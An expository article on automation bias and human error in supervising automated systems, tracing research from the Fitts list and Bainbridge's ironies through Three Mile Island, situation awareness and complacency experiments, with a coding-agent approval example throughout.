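# Automation bias and human error in supervising automated systems

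## What supervising an automated system involves and how it fails

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing other available information. It is one of several related errors that people make when they supervise machines. They miss problems that the machine fails to flag, follow it when it is wrong, and sometimes override it when it is right. Psychologists and engineers first studied these errors in cockpits and control rooms. The same errors now matter to doctors who read scans with software and to programmers who let AI agents run commands on their computers. An *overseer* here is anyone who monitors an automated system, reviews its output or approves its actions. An *aid* is an automated system that gives a person warnings, diagnoses, recommendations or proposed actions.

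For example, a programmer whose disk is nearly full asks a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to read files, write code and run commands) to free some space. The agent searches the project, then shows her a command that would delete a folder named "cache_old". It waits for her to approve or refuse, because its settings require her consent before it deletes anything. A settings file elsewhere in the project shows that the billing program keeps its only copy of last month's invoices in that folder, though the name suggests it holds files no longer needed. She could find this out in under a minute, but she has already answered eleven such requests that morning, all harmless.

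### Monitoring, reviewing and approving

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into two basic activities, monitoring and intervening. According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), someone who supervises an AI system while it runs can intervene by taking over manually, overwriting an output, or stopping the system and calling in others, such as its developers. How hard it is to monitor and intervene depends a good deal on what happens if the overseer does nothing.

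When a person monitors a running process, it continues unless they stop it. If the agent had standing permission to tidy the disk, the programmer would have a scrolling log and a stop button, and the invoices would be deleted unless she spotted the right line in time. She would have to decide where to look and when. When a person reviews a recommendation, they still take the action themselves. The agent might write that "cache_old" looks safe to delete, and the programmer would then type the command or leave the folder alone. A radiologist who reads a scan alongside a program's estimate of the probability of a haemorrhage is in the same position.

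The agent needs the programmer's approval before it runs the delete command, so the command cannot run while she is away from her desk. This arrangement is less safe than it looks, because she can approve with one click but has to investigate to have good grounds for refusing. She also judges the request as the agent worded it.

The programmer is also both a user and an overseer. Gaube and colleagues treat these as roles that one person can hold together, as a radiologist does when she works with a diagnostic program and also overrides and reports its mistakes. The programmer wants the disk cleared before lunch, but as an overseer she has to be willing to hold up the work she asked for.

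*Function allocation* is the engineering term for deciding which tasks, and which authority, go to people and which to machines. For example, a system's designers might let an agent read files freely but require it to ask a person before deleting them. This rule makes sense only if the person looks at something the agent did not. If the agent proposes a deletion because of the folder's name and the person approves it for the same reason, the system has only one of the two checks its designers intended.

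*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes an irony in many allocations of this kind. Developers build AI systems to do better than human experts, then appoint those same experts to supervise them. Supervision can still work, and the paper also cites cases in which operators caught the errors of automated systems.

### The possible outcomes

Two facts decide how a request for approval turns out: whether the aid is right, and whether the person goes along with it.

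| | Person goes along | Person overrides or acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | Good advice taken | Good advice rejected, or a wrong intervention |
| Aid is wrong | Commission error | Bad advice caught |
| Aid stays silent about a real problem | Omission error | Problem found without help |

If the programmer approves the deletion and loses the invoices, she makes a *commission error*, which means approving a wrong recommendation although evidence against it was available. If nothing she could check had shown what the billing program usually does, her approval would have done the same damage, but it would be odd to call it her error.

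Now suppose the folder really is junk, but the programmer refuses out of caution. She has rejected good advice, and the disk fills up overnight and a scheduled job fails. A *wrong intervention* goes further than a refusal, which leaves things as they were. It is a needless human action that stops the automation from doing something it was doing correctly. Say the agent is copying the database to a second folder before an upgrade. The programmer sees the free space shrinking, thinks the copying is causing her trouble and stops it, and the upgrade then goes ahead without a backup.

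The bottom row covers silent aids, which give the person no proposal to follow or override. The agent in the example asks before it deletes a file, but the settings let it move one file on top of another without consent, which can also destroy a file. The log records the move, but the programmer has got used to looking up when a request appears, so she misses the overwrite. This is an *omission error*, a failure to notice a problem because the automation did not flag it. A good aid is also silent when all is well, so the person cannot be sure from silence alone whether something is wrong. Omissions are hard for researchers to study because they leave no click to record.

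### Two meanings of "error of commission"

These definitions come from experimental psychology. In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center on five studies, Skitka defined omission errors as failures to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. She defined commission errors as following an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still describes automation bias as covering both overlooking problems and following bad advice.

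Engineers who calculate the risk of nuclear accidents use the term "error of commission" differently. Their method, probabilistic safety assessment, estimates how often combinations of equipment failure and human failure would lead to disaster. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Errors of Commission in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2000) identifies an error of commission by its consequence, which is that a component, system or function becomes unavailable. An omission is a lack of action and leaves the state of the plant unchanged.

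Engineers do not agree on what counts as an error of commission. *Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018), a review of human reliability analysis for Nordic nuclear operators, describes an older method that counts any incorrect performance of a task, such as choosing the wrong switch or acting too early. More recent American guidance defines it as an overt unsafe action that leaves the plant in a worse state, such as shutting off running safety-injection pumps, which force cooling water into a reactor, or blocking the signals that start safety equipment automatically.

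These things can happen without an aid recommending anything. The psychologists' commission error means going along with automation that is wrong, whereas most of the engineers' examples involve defeating automation that is right. A reader who confused the two would draw the opposite lesson about whether the operators trusted their machines too much or too little. From here on, "commission error" has only the psychologists' meaning, and "wrong intervention" means an action that defeats a correctly working function.

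Wrong interventions are also harder to foresee than omissions, because a procedure lists the steps an operator might omit, but there is no limit to what an operator might needlessly do. A survey of nuclear plants and technical organisations by He and colleagues covered harmful actions taken after an accident has begun. Of the 17 that answered the question, four explicitly modelled such actions and their effects, and six did not consider them at all. The other seven allowed for them when estimating error probabilities, but it was unclear whether they had traced the effects. The review recommends concentrating on actions that result from misreading the situation, because operators are less likely to correct these.

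### Bias, complacency and situation awareness

The table sorts cases by outcome, so it doesn't show the overseer's reasoning. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice. The programmer may overlook the signs of an error, in this case by never opening the settings file. Or she may open it, see the reference to invoices, and conclude that the agent must know something she doesn't. Either way, she relies on the agent's proposal instead of weighing the evidence herself.

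*Complacency* means checking an automated process less often than its actual failure rate and the stakes warrant. Suppose the programmer inspected the folder before each of her first five approvals and has not inspected it since. She is complacent if the agent errs once in fifty deletions and there are no backups, but she is using her time sensibly if it errs once in a hundred thousand and every file has a copy. Judging whether a drop in checking is complacent therefore requires knowing how reliable the system is and how much harm a failure would do.

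Researchers divide *situation awareness* into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. For the programmer, this would mean seeing which folder the command names, knowing that the billing program uses it and foreseeing that Friday's invoices will not go out. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) identifies situation awareness and warranted trust as the two central aspects of effective oversight. Warranted trust is the ability to judge when to rely on a system's outputs and when to reject them.

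An overseer can lack this awareness for reasons that have little to do with diligence. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must detect it, and she must interpret it correctly. In the example, the reference to invoices is available, but not on the screen where she makes her decision. A better approval screen might help her more than a warning to be careful.

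### Why agreement is a poor measure

An overseer's approval rate is the easiest thing to count because a computer log records it automatically. Researchers have measured this rate for coding agents. But a high rate does not by itself show bias. If a programmer reviews 100 correct proposals and accepts 97, she may be doing very well, and her only mistakes are the three refusals.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach the problem through signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells a signal from its background. For an overseer the signal is a wrong proposal. Let *h* be the share of wrong proposals that she catches, so that her miss rate is 1 − *h*, and let *f* be the share of right proposals that she rejects. If a fraction *p* of all proposals is wrong, then

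agreement rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *h*).

When the aid is good, *p* is small and the second term almost disappears. The agreement rate then reflects *f* and gives hardly any information about *h*, which is what most people want to know. In an invented example, three reviewers each receive 1,020 proposals, of which 1,000 are right and 20 are wrong. The third reviewer rejects 48 at random without reading any of them.

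| Reviewer | Right proposals approved | Wrong proposals caught | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 970 | 18 | 95.3% |
| Trusting | 970 | 2 | 96.9% |
| Not reading | about 953 | about 1 | 95.3% |

The careful reviewer lets two wrong commands through and the trusting reviewer lets 18 through, but their agreement rates differ by less than two percentage points. The careful reviewer and the one who reads nothing have exactly the same agreement rate.

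The catch rate is also insufficient by itself, since a reviewer can catch all 20 errors by refusing everything. Signal detection theory combines the catch rate, *h*, and the rate of needless refusals, *f*, into a measure of sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The careful reviewer scores about 3.2, the trusting one scores 0.6, and the one who does not read scores zero. How many needless refusals are acceptable for each extra catch is a separate question, and depends on whether a miss loses a minute's work or a month's invoices.

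Real people produce the same pattern. In one of her experiments Skitka had 80 students perform simulated flight tasks on a desktop computer, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them what to do. She warned these students that the aid could err and that their gauges and map never did. Out of 100 events the aid was right about 88, gave a wrong directive on six and was silent on six. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, and students without it to 83.68. On total score, then, the aid helped. But the students who had it followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and they missed 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce. Students without the aid missed only 0.18 of those same six. (Skitka's discussion says that the aided group caught 65 per cent of the unannounced events, though her own mean implies 59.)

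If correct responses to correct directives count as agreement, her averages imply that the students followed about 93 per cent of the aid's directives. They resisted only about a third of the wrong ones.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of rate. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues describe a still more demanding standard, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Skitka's students with the aid clearly beat those without it. But carrying out every one of the aid's directives without supervision would have scored 88, and the students' supervision added two thirds of a point to that. They corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 failures but got about five events wrong that it had right, some of them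 perhaps because they were slow and not because they distrusted it.

Skitka could work all this out because she had planted the errors herself. The programmer's employer has no list of the wrong commands the programmer was shown. It learns only of those she refused and those that later did visible damage, and the log records the rest as ordinary approvals. To estimate her catch rate, the employer would need *planted test cases*, known errors inserted into her normal work to see how many she stops.

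## Dividing work between people and machines, 1951 to 1983

Someone decided that the coding agent may read files on its own but needs the programmer's consent to delete them. Research on how to make such decisions began in 1951, when a group of American psychologists considered the future of air traffic control. Their editor, Paul Fitts, had already studied accidents with a colleague, Jones. Woods and Cook recount in *Perspectives on Human Error* that investigators in 1947 blamed military crashes on the pilots. Fitts and Jones then examined how pilots used their cockpits, and found that the design of the dials and the layout of the controls led them to misread instruments or operate the wrong control relatively often, especially when busy.

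### The Fitts list

*Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (Fitts and nine co-authors, 1951) lists what people and machines each do better. Its eleven statements are shortened here.

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
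| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and his colleagues were comparing people with the machines of 1951, and they added that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Designers nevertheless drew a simple and lasting rule from the list: automate whatever a machine does better and give the rest to a person. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the rule as a fair description of how automation spreads. It cites a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique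 for allocating functions.

A designer who follows this rule can leave people with the job of monitoring without ever deciding to. Suppose engineers apply it to a chemical plant. Holding a temperature steady is routine, so a controller does it, and a computer does the calculations. The operator keeps judgment and improvisation, which matter mainly when something has gone wrong. On most days nothing has, so the operator spends the shift waiting for a problem that requires a person, and has to notice when one occurs.

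The share of work done by people also tends to shrink. As de Winter and Dodou report, Fitts argued in 1962 that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers could use that knowledge to build a machine that performs it at least as well. Inductive reasoning was a human strength in 1951, but by 2011 computers could do it using machine learning.

The list seems to support assigning monitoring to either people or machines. It credits people with detecting faint signals and perceiving patterns, but it assigns routine, repetitive work to machines, and watching a steady process is very routine. The eleven statements compare abilities but don't address how long a person can sustain them.

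### How long people can keep watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force needed to know how long radar operators could usefully search for submarines. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied the question. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move in steps around a blank dial and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice its usual distance. They caught fewer of these jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the *vigilance decrement*.

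Later writers differ on how strict the limit is. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, describes focused attention as very difficult to sustain for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites Mackworth for the stronger claim that it is impossible for even a highly motivated person to keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. "Impossible" overstates the decline, because people who miss more signals still catch some. However, Mackworth's watchers saw a double jump every few minutes, whereas a plant operator may wait years for a particular fault.

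Fitts and his co-authors urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. They wrote that a controller could not make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having understood the traffic for a short time beforehand. They also expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their skill in manual control, and they recommended giving people active roles. Designers remembered the list better than these warnings. Fitts came to regret the list, and in 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Later critics went further and argued that automating a task changes the human work around it in ways no such list can predict.

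### Ten levels of automation

The Fitts rule gives each task to a person or a machine, but many systems divide a single decision between them. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews one example, undersea vehicles with mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance with a computer's help. It ranks the possible divisions on a scale of ten levels. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) gives a later version by Sheridan, which in outline runs as follows.

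| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does everything |
| 2 | Sets out the possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| **5** | **Carries out its suggestion if the person approves** |
| **6** | **Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in a limited time** |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
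| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The coding agent works at level 5 when it asks before deleting a folder. It would work at level 6 if its settings let it delete the folder after thirty seconds without an answer. The person can stop the deletion at either level, but if she has gone to lunch, the level 5 agent waits while the level 6 agent deletes the invoices. A designer who moves a system from level 5 to level 6 makes its safety depend on someone paying attention at the right moment, an ability Mackworth found to be weak.

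At level 5, the machine does not act if the person is absent, but the person can still approve its commands carelessly. Cummings notes that the scale describes who has final authority and, to a much lesser extent, how the person and the machine work together. A programmer who approves commands without reading them is therefore at the same level as one who reads them all. Cummings adds that nobody intended the levels as rigid design criteria, though they gave engineers a way to discuss competing designs.

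The scale also leaves out the power many operators have to undo what the machine did. They may have this power even at level 7 and above, where the machine acts before anyone hears of it. The operators at Three Mile Island had it in 1979.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. The reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stayed stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, over a third of the system's capacity.

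A light in the control room showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but the light did not indicate the valve's position.

High-pressure injection, a safety system that forces water into the reactor, came on automatically, which was the right response to a leak. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank attached to the cooling system in which a cushion of steam absorbs changes in pressure. The level was high, which normally means the system holds too much water. This time, the open valve was at the top of the tank, and steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water up towards it, so the gauge read high while the reactor was running short of water.

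The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the operators were conditioned to hold the pressurizer at a specified level. They feared that the plant was "going solid", meaning that it was filling with water and losing its steam cushion, so they cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. For long periods that day, the injection was too slow or stopped entirely, and much of the core was out of the water and severely damaged. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the flow.

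The operators were wrong to cut the flow, but they had accepted the light and the gauge without finding out what either measured, so it would be misleading to say that they trusted their machines too little. Given those readings, cutting the flow made sense, an example of what researchers call local rationality. Telling them to rely more on automation would have helped with the pumps but not with the light. Woods and Cook object to inquiries that end once they have found someone who could have acted differently. Here a valve that closed, or a light that showed the valve's true position, could also have prevented the damage.

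### Counting needless actions

The accident exposed a gap in probabilistic safety assessment, which left out the chance that operators would turn off a working safety system. An analyst starts with an event such as a leak, considers whether each safety function then works, and multiplies the probabilities along every path that ends in damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor has such a leak once in 100 years and that injection fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. The analyst then expects core damage by this path once in 100,000 years. If operators also turn off a working injection system in one leak out of 50, their action causes core damage once in 5,000 years, and leaving it out understates the risk about twentyfold.

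An analyst assessing an emergency procedure with 20 steps has 20 possible omissions to consider. But an operator at a panel with 200 controls could take any of 200 needless actions at any moment, or any of 19,900 pairs of them. Most would do no harm, and some would do harm only when the plant is in a particular condition, so the analyst can't judge an action without specifying when it happens and what else has failed.

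Starting from the safety functions makes the search manageable, because a plant has far fewer of them than possible actions. For each function, an analyst can ask what would persuade a competent operator to switch it off. For example, a high pressurizer level during a leak could lead an operator to switch off injection. The advice from He and colleagues to concentrate on misread situations leads to the same kind of search.

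Predicting how often operators would be persuaded is harder. Woods and Cook judge that researchers can often predict what kind of error people will make but are very weak at predicting how many and when. Because a safety assessment requires an estimate of how many, this weakness may partly explain why so few of the organisations that He and colleagues surveyed modelled such actions explicitly.

### Bainbridge's ironies

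In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked how automation affects the person who has to deal with its failures. She wrote mainly about process plants, and began with designers who consider operators unreliable and want to remove them. These designers can make mistakes too, and their mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. They also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, chosen with little thought about how to support the person doing them.

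One of those tasks is taking over when the automation fails. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. He may then be unable to tell whether the fault or his own corrections are causing the swings. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong.

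Knowledge also fades, and researchers have since measured this loss among doctors. Bainbridge argued that people best recall the knowledge they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. The first people to monitor automated plants had previously run them by hand, and she reported a concern that the plants relied on skills that the next generation of operators would never acquire. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over at an alarm doesn't have that time.

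One remedy is practice, either at the controls for part of each shift or on a simulator, but nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, and written procedures cannot cover every case. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to provide intelligence. Three Mile Island illustrates the problem, because the operators followed a rule about the pressurizer level in a situation where the rule was wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

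The operator's other task is to check that the automation is working. People cannot stay alert for rare faults for long, so designers add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge saw a more serious difficulty in the fact that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it works properly. The computer weighs more factors, more quickly and by more precise criteria, so no human can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" if the company bought the computer because human judgment was inadequate, since the operator then has no sound basis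 for judging the decisions.

Bainbridge's paper supports its argument with other people's studies, and parts of the argument were not new. De Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 report had already raised the problems of operators taking over from machines and losing their skills. Bainbridge's argument about the difficulty of checking a computer's decisions goes beyond those warnings, and it is strongest where the operator would have to repeat the computer's work to judge it. She saw that designers could make the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that a person could follow, though this would make it less efficient. Even then, checking takes effort. She mentions a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with a computer's help because the operator made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

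However, checking a result can be much easier than producing it. The programmer could not search the whole project as fast as her agent, but she only needs to check one settings file. She can do this as long as she has her own access to the file and some reason to open it on the twelfth request.

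## Situation awareness and complacency, 1988 to 2000

Bainbridge argued that people who monitor automation will be badly prepared to take over from it. To test this, researchers needed to find out what an operator knows about a process while a machine is running it, and whether she would notice if the machine failed. Between 1988 and 2000 they developed methods for both, and their work spread the terms "situation awareness" and "complacency". Accident investigators also used these terms, but critics objected that the terms only rename the failures they are supposed to explain.

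### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, divided situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection (anticipating what comes next). Each level depends on the one before it, but a person can succeed at one and fail at the next.

Suppose a pilot is approaching an airport in cloud at 150 knots, with a ridge ahead and the autopilot controlling the descent. The planned path slopes down at 3.3 degrees, which at that speed means losing about 880 feet a minute, but the aircraft is losing 3,300 feet a minute.

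| Level | What the pilot needs to know | How she could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The aircraft is losing 3,300 feet a minute | She is talking to the controller and doesn't look at the gauge |
| Comprehension | This is almost four times the planned rate, so the aircraft is below its path | She reads the number but thinks it is normal for this airport |
| Projection | The aircraft will be down to the height of the ridge in about a minute | She knows she is low, but doesn't work out how little time she has and finishes a checklist first |

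All three failures lead to the same crash, but each needs a different remedy. A brighter gauge would help only the pilot who didn't look. A display showing the actual path beside the planned one would help the pilot who misjudged the number, and a warning of terrain ahead would help the pilot who finished her checklist.

In *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)*, Endsley (1988) proposed a way to measure a pilot's situation awareness in a simulator. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the pilot can't predict, blanks the displays and asks her questions such as how fast the aircraft is descending, whether it is above or below its planned path, and how high it will be in one minute. The experimenter compares her answers with what the simulator recorded, then restarts the flight.

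With this method, a researcher can score a pilot's awareness before anything goes wrong and find poor awareness on a flight that ends safely. But because the displays are blank, it is partly a test of memory. A pilot who doesn't remember the descent rate, but knows where to find it and would check it in time, gets no credit. The researcher also decides which facts matter by choosing the questions.

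### Taking over after a failure

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the difficulty of detecting a failure and taking over after automation has been doing the work. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it using a car-navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend decisions. They compared five ways of sharing the work:

- the person decided without the program
- the program made a recommendation and the person decided
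- the program carried out its choice if the person agreed
- the program carried out its choice unless the person vetoed it
- the program decided and acted alone

The program then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Endsley and Kiris found that low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control participants had kept while the program was working.

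The loss was mainly in comprehension. Participants who had used the automation could report the basic facts of the situation about as well as those who had worked by hand, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the task.

This pattern led Endsley and Kiris to blame passive processing. If people had instead stopped paying attention because they trusted the program, or if the automation had deprived them of information that manual work provides, one would expect them to know fewer of the basic facts as well. The automation had clearly removed the need to do anything with the facts. Someone choosing a route has to compare the options and work out what a delay on one road means for the whole journey, while someone watching a program choose can read the same information without making the comparison.

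The programmer from the earlier example could be in this position even after reading her agent's request carefully. She might remember the folder's name and size but never have asked what uses it, because the agent had already reached a conclusion. More information might not help unless she had to use it.

Endsley and Kiris called the shift to passive processing "most likely responsible", a suitably cautious claim. Awareness and decision speed both changed when they varied the amount of control, but this doesn't prove that the loss of awareness caused the delay. People who had been watching may also have been slow because they had to switch to a different kind of work.

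The obvious lesson for designers was to choose an intermediate level of automation that keeps the person involved. Endsley and David Kaber tested a wider range of levels on a simulated control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), and found that it matters which part of the work the person keeps. People recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. Their awareness was higher when the automation chose between options, but this improved performance only slightly.

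Later results were also inconsistent. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, cite a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people using the more highly automated of two aids spent more time checking its diagnoses and returned to manual work more successfully. But only that aid gave them a fixed period in which to veto its actions, so the difference in time pressure may explain the result.

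### Steady reliability and missed failures

Aviation safety analysts already used the word "complacency" in the 1970s. The coding manual for NASA's incident-reporting system defined it as self-satisfaction that could reduce vigilance because a person assumed, without justification, that all was well. An analyst reading an incident report can't observe that state of mind.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, looked for a measurable effect on behaviour. They ran two experiments with 40 people in all, using a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*.

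Each participant had three tasks: keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, pumping fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervising an automated system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge shifted away from its normal position. The automation usually detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected the problem within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

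For half the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some of them and nine for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between those two rates from block to block.

The researchers predicted that steady automation would produce more complacency. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that this attitude grows stronger if the device keeps behaving in the same way. A person whose automation changed every ten minutes would have less chance to form such an attitude.

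The results agreed with the prediction. People with the variable automation caught about 82 per cent of the faults it missed, and people with the constant automation caught about 33 per cent. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. In the final 20 minutes the experimenters switched the automation off, so the participants had to find every fault themselves. The constant-automation group improved but still caught fewer faults than the variable-automation group.

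Surprisingly, the level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People whose automation missed seven faults every ten minutes did no better, on average, than those whose automation missed two. But if the participants were divided evenly, each level had only about six people, too few to rule out a real difference.

The difference between 33 and 82 per cent is large enough to outweigh a considerable difference in the reliability of the automation itself. The better constant system caught 87.5 per cent of faults. If the 33 per cent applies at both levels of constant reliability, a person would catch about a third of the remainder, raising the total to about 92 per cent. The variable system caught only 72 per cent on average, but a person catching 82 per cent of the remainder would raise the total to about 95 per cent. This would not justify making good automation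 worse, because a constant system that caught 99 per cent of faults by itself would outperform both, even with an inattentive supervisor.

When Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Evidently, people could supervise steady automation well when they had nothing else to do, at least for the length of a laboratory session. The problem appeared when they had to divide their attention, as pilots usually do, and as a programmer does when she answers an agent's requests while writing her own code.

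Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in tracking or fuel management, which suggests that people with the variable automation did not neglect these tasks to watch the gauges. The instructions, however, are a reason for caution about the word "complacency". The experimenters told everyone to focus on the other two tasks because monitoring would be automated, but also told them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed. Someone who rarely looked at the gauges was following part of these instructions. Both groups received the same instructions, so these can't explain why the groups differed in monitoring, but they make it harder to say how much checking would have been enough.

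### Mode confusion

Checking a display more often helps only if the person can interpret it. A *mode* is a setting that changes what a machine does with the same input, or what the same number on a display means. On the Airbus A320, pilots used the same knob to set a descent as either an angle or a speed. The entry for a 3.3-degree slope in one mode was almost the same as the entry for a descent of 3,300 feet a minute in the other. SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, lists confusion between the two modes as a possible factor in the crash of an A320 on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992.

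Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied mode confusion in the 1990s by surveying airline pilots and watching them fly simulators. Even experienced pilots sometimes lost track of which mode the automation was in or failed to predict what it would do next, partly because it could change modes without a new instruction, for example when the aircraft reached a certain altitude. People using older machines usually made mode errors by taking an action, such as entering a number in the wrong mode, but someone supervising a system that changes its own mode can make an error by failing to act, because she doesn't notice that an earlier instruction no longer has the effect she expects.

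In Endsley's terms, mode confusion is often a failure of comprehension. The pilot sees the number but misunderstands it, so her projection of the aircraft's path is wrong too. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, also treat mode error as an error by the designer. They discuss countermeasures including better feedback, training that gives operators a more accurate idea of how the system works, and "forcing functions", which block an action until the person meets a condition. A designer could also avoid the A320 problem by making angles and speeds look unmistakably different.

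### Do these terms explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a concept that seems scientific but explains very little. They argued that researchers replace such concepts with other broad labels instead of breaking them down into things they can measure, that no observation could show the explanations to be false, and that people apply the labels to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted the field to focus less on states of mind, which researchers have to infer, and more on characteristics of performance.

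Accident investigations best illustrate the charge that no observation could refute the explanation. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeats an example from the researcher John Flach. An investigator says that a crew lost situation awareness because they were complacent. Asked how he knows, he answers that they lost situation awareness. He would have said the same about any crew that missed something important, so he has learned nothing about this crew.

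Dekker adds that hindsight makes the diagnosis almost automatic, because an investigator who knows which facts mattered can always find one that the operator didn't have in mind. According to Dekker, 85 per cent of the reports by Australia's transport-safety investigators in 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness. American investigators cited both lost awareness and complacency to explain why a crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. Psychologists introduced the term "situation awareness" to study how people work with equipment, but it has also been used to blame them. Dekker describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and was therefore negligent.

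Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the general criticism in 2008. They argued that researchers can define and measure situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, and cited a large body of experiments on each. They described situation awareness as a continuing diagnosis of a changing situation, separate from both the decision about what to do and the resulting performance. For example, one pilot may know that she is too low and still pull up too late, while another may have no idea that she is low and miss the ridge by luck. If researchers can identify both cases, then situation awareness means something different from a good outcome.

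This reply answers the objection when awareness has been measured separately. Endsley and Kiris measured what people understood as well as how quickly they decided, and the two could have turned out to be unrelated. The reply doesn't help an investigator whose only evidence of lost awareness is the crash. Dekker would also say that defining the term carefully in a laboratory doesn't stop a prosecutor from using it loosely.

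*Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to Dekker, argues instead that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, could hardly have lost an awareness of the valve's position that their indicator light had never given them. An investigator who takes this view would trace where the information was and who or what failed to pass it on.

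The dispute continues. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) calls the 2004 critique "thoroughly debunked" by the 2008 reply. It also disputes claims by Bakdash and colleagues that measures of situation awareness correlate poorly with performance. "Debunked" seems too strong, because showing that researchers can measure awareness doesn't justify diagnosing its loss without measuring it. A weak correlation with performance would not make the concept circular, but it would make it less useful to designers trying to prevent failures by improving awareness.

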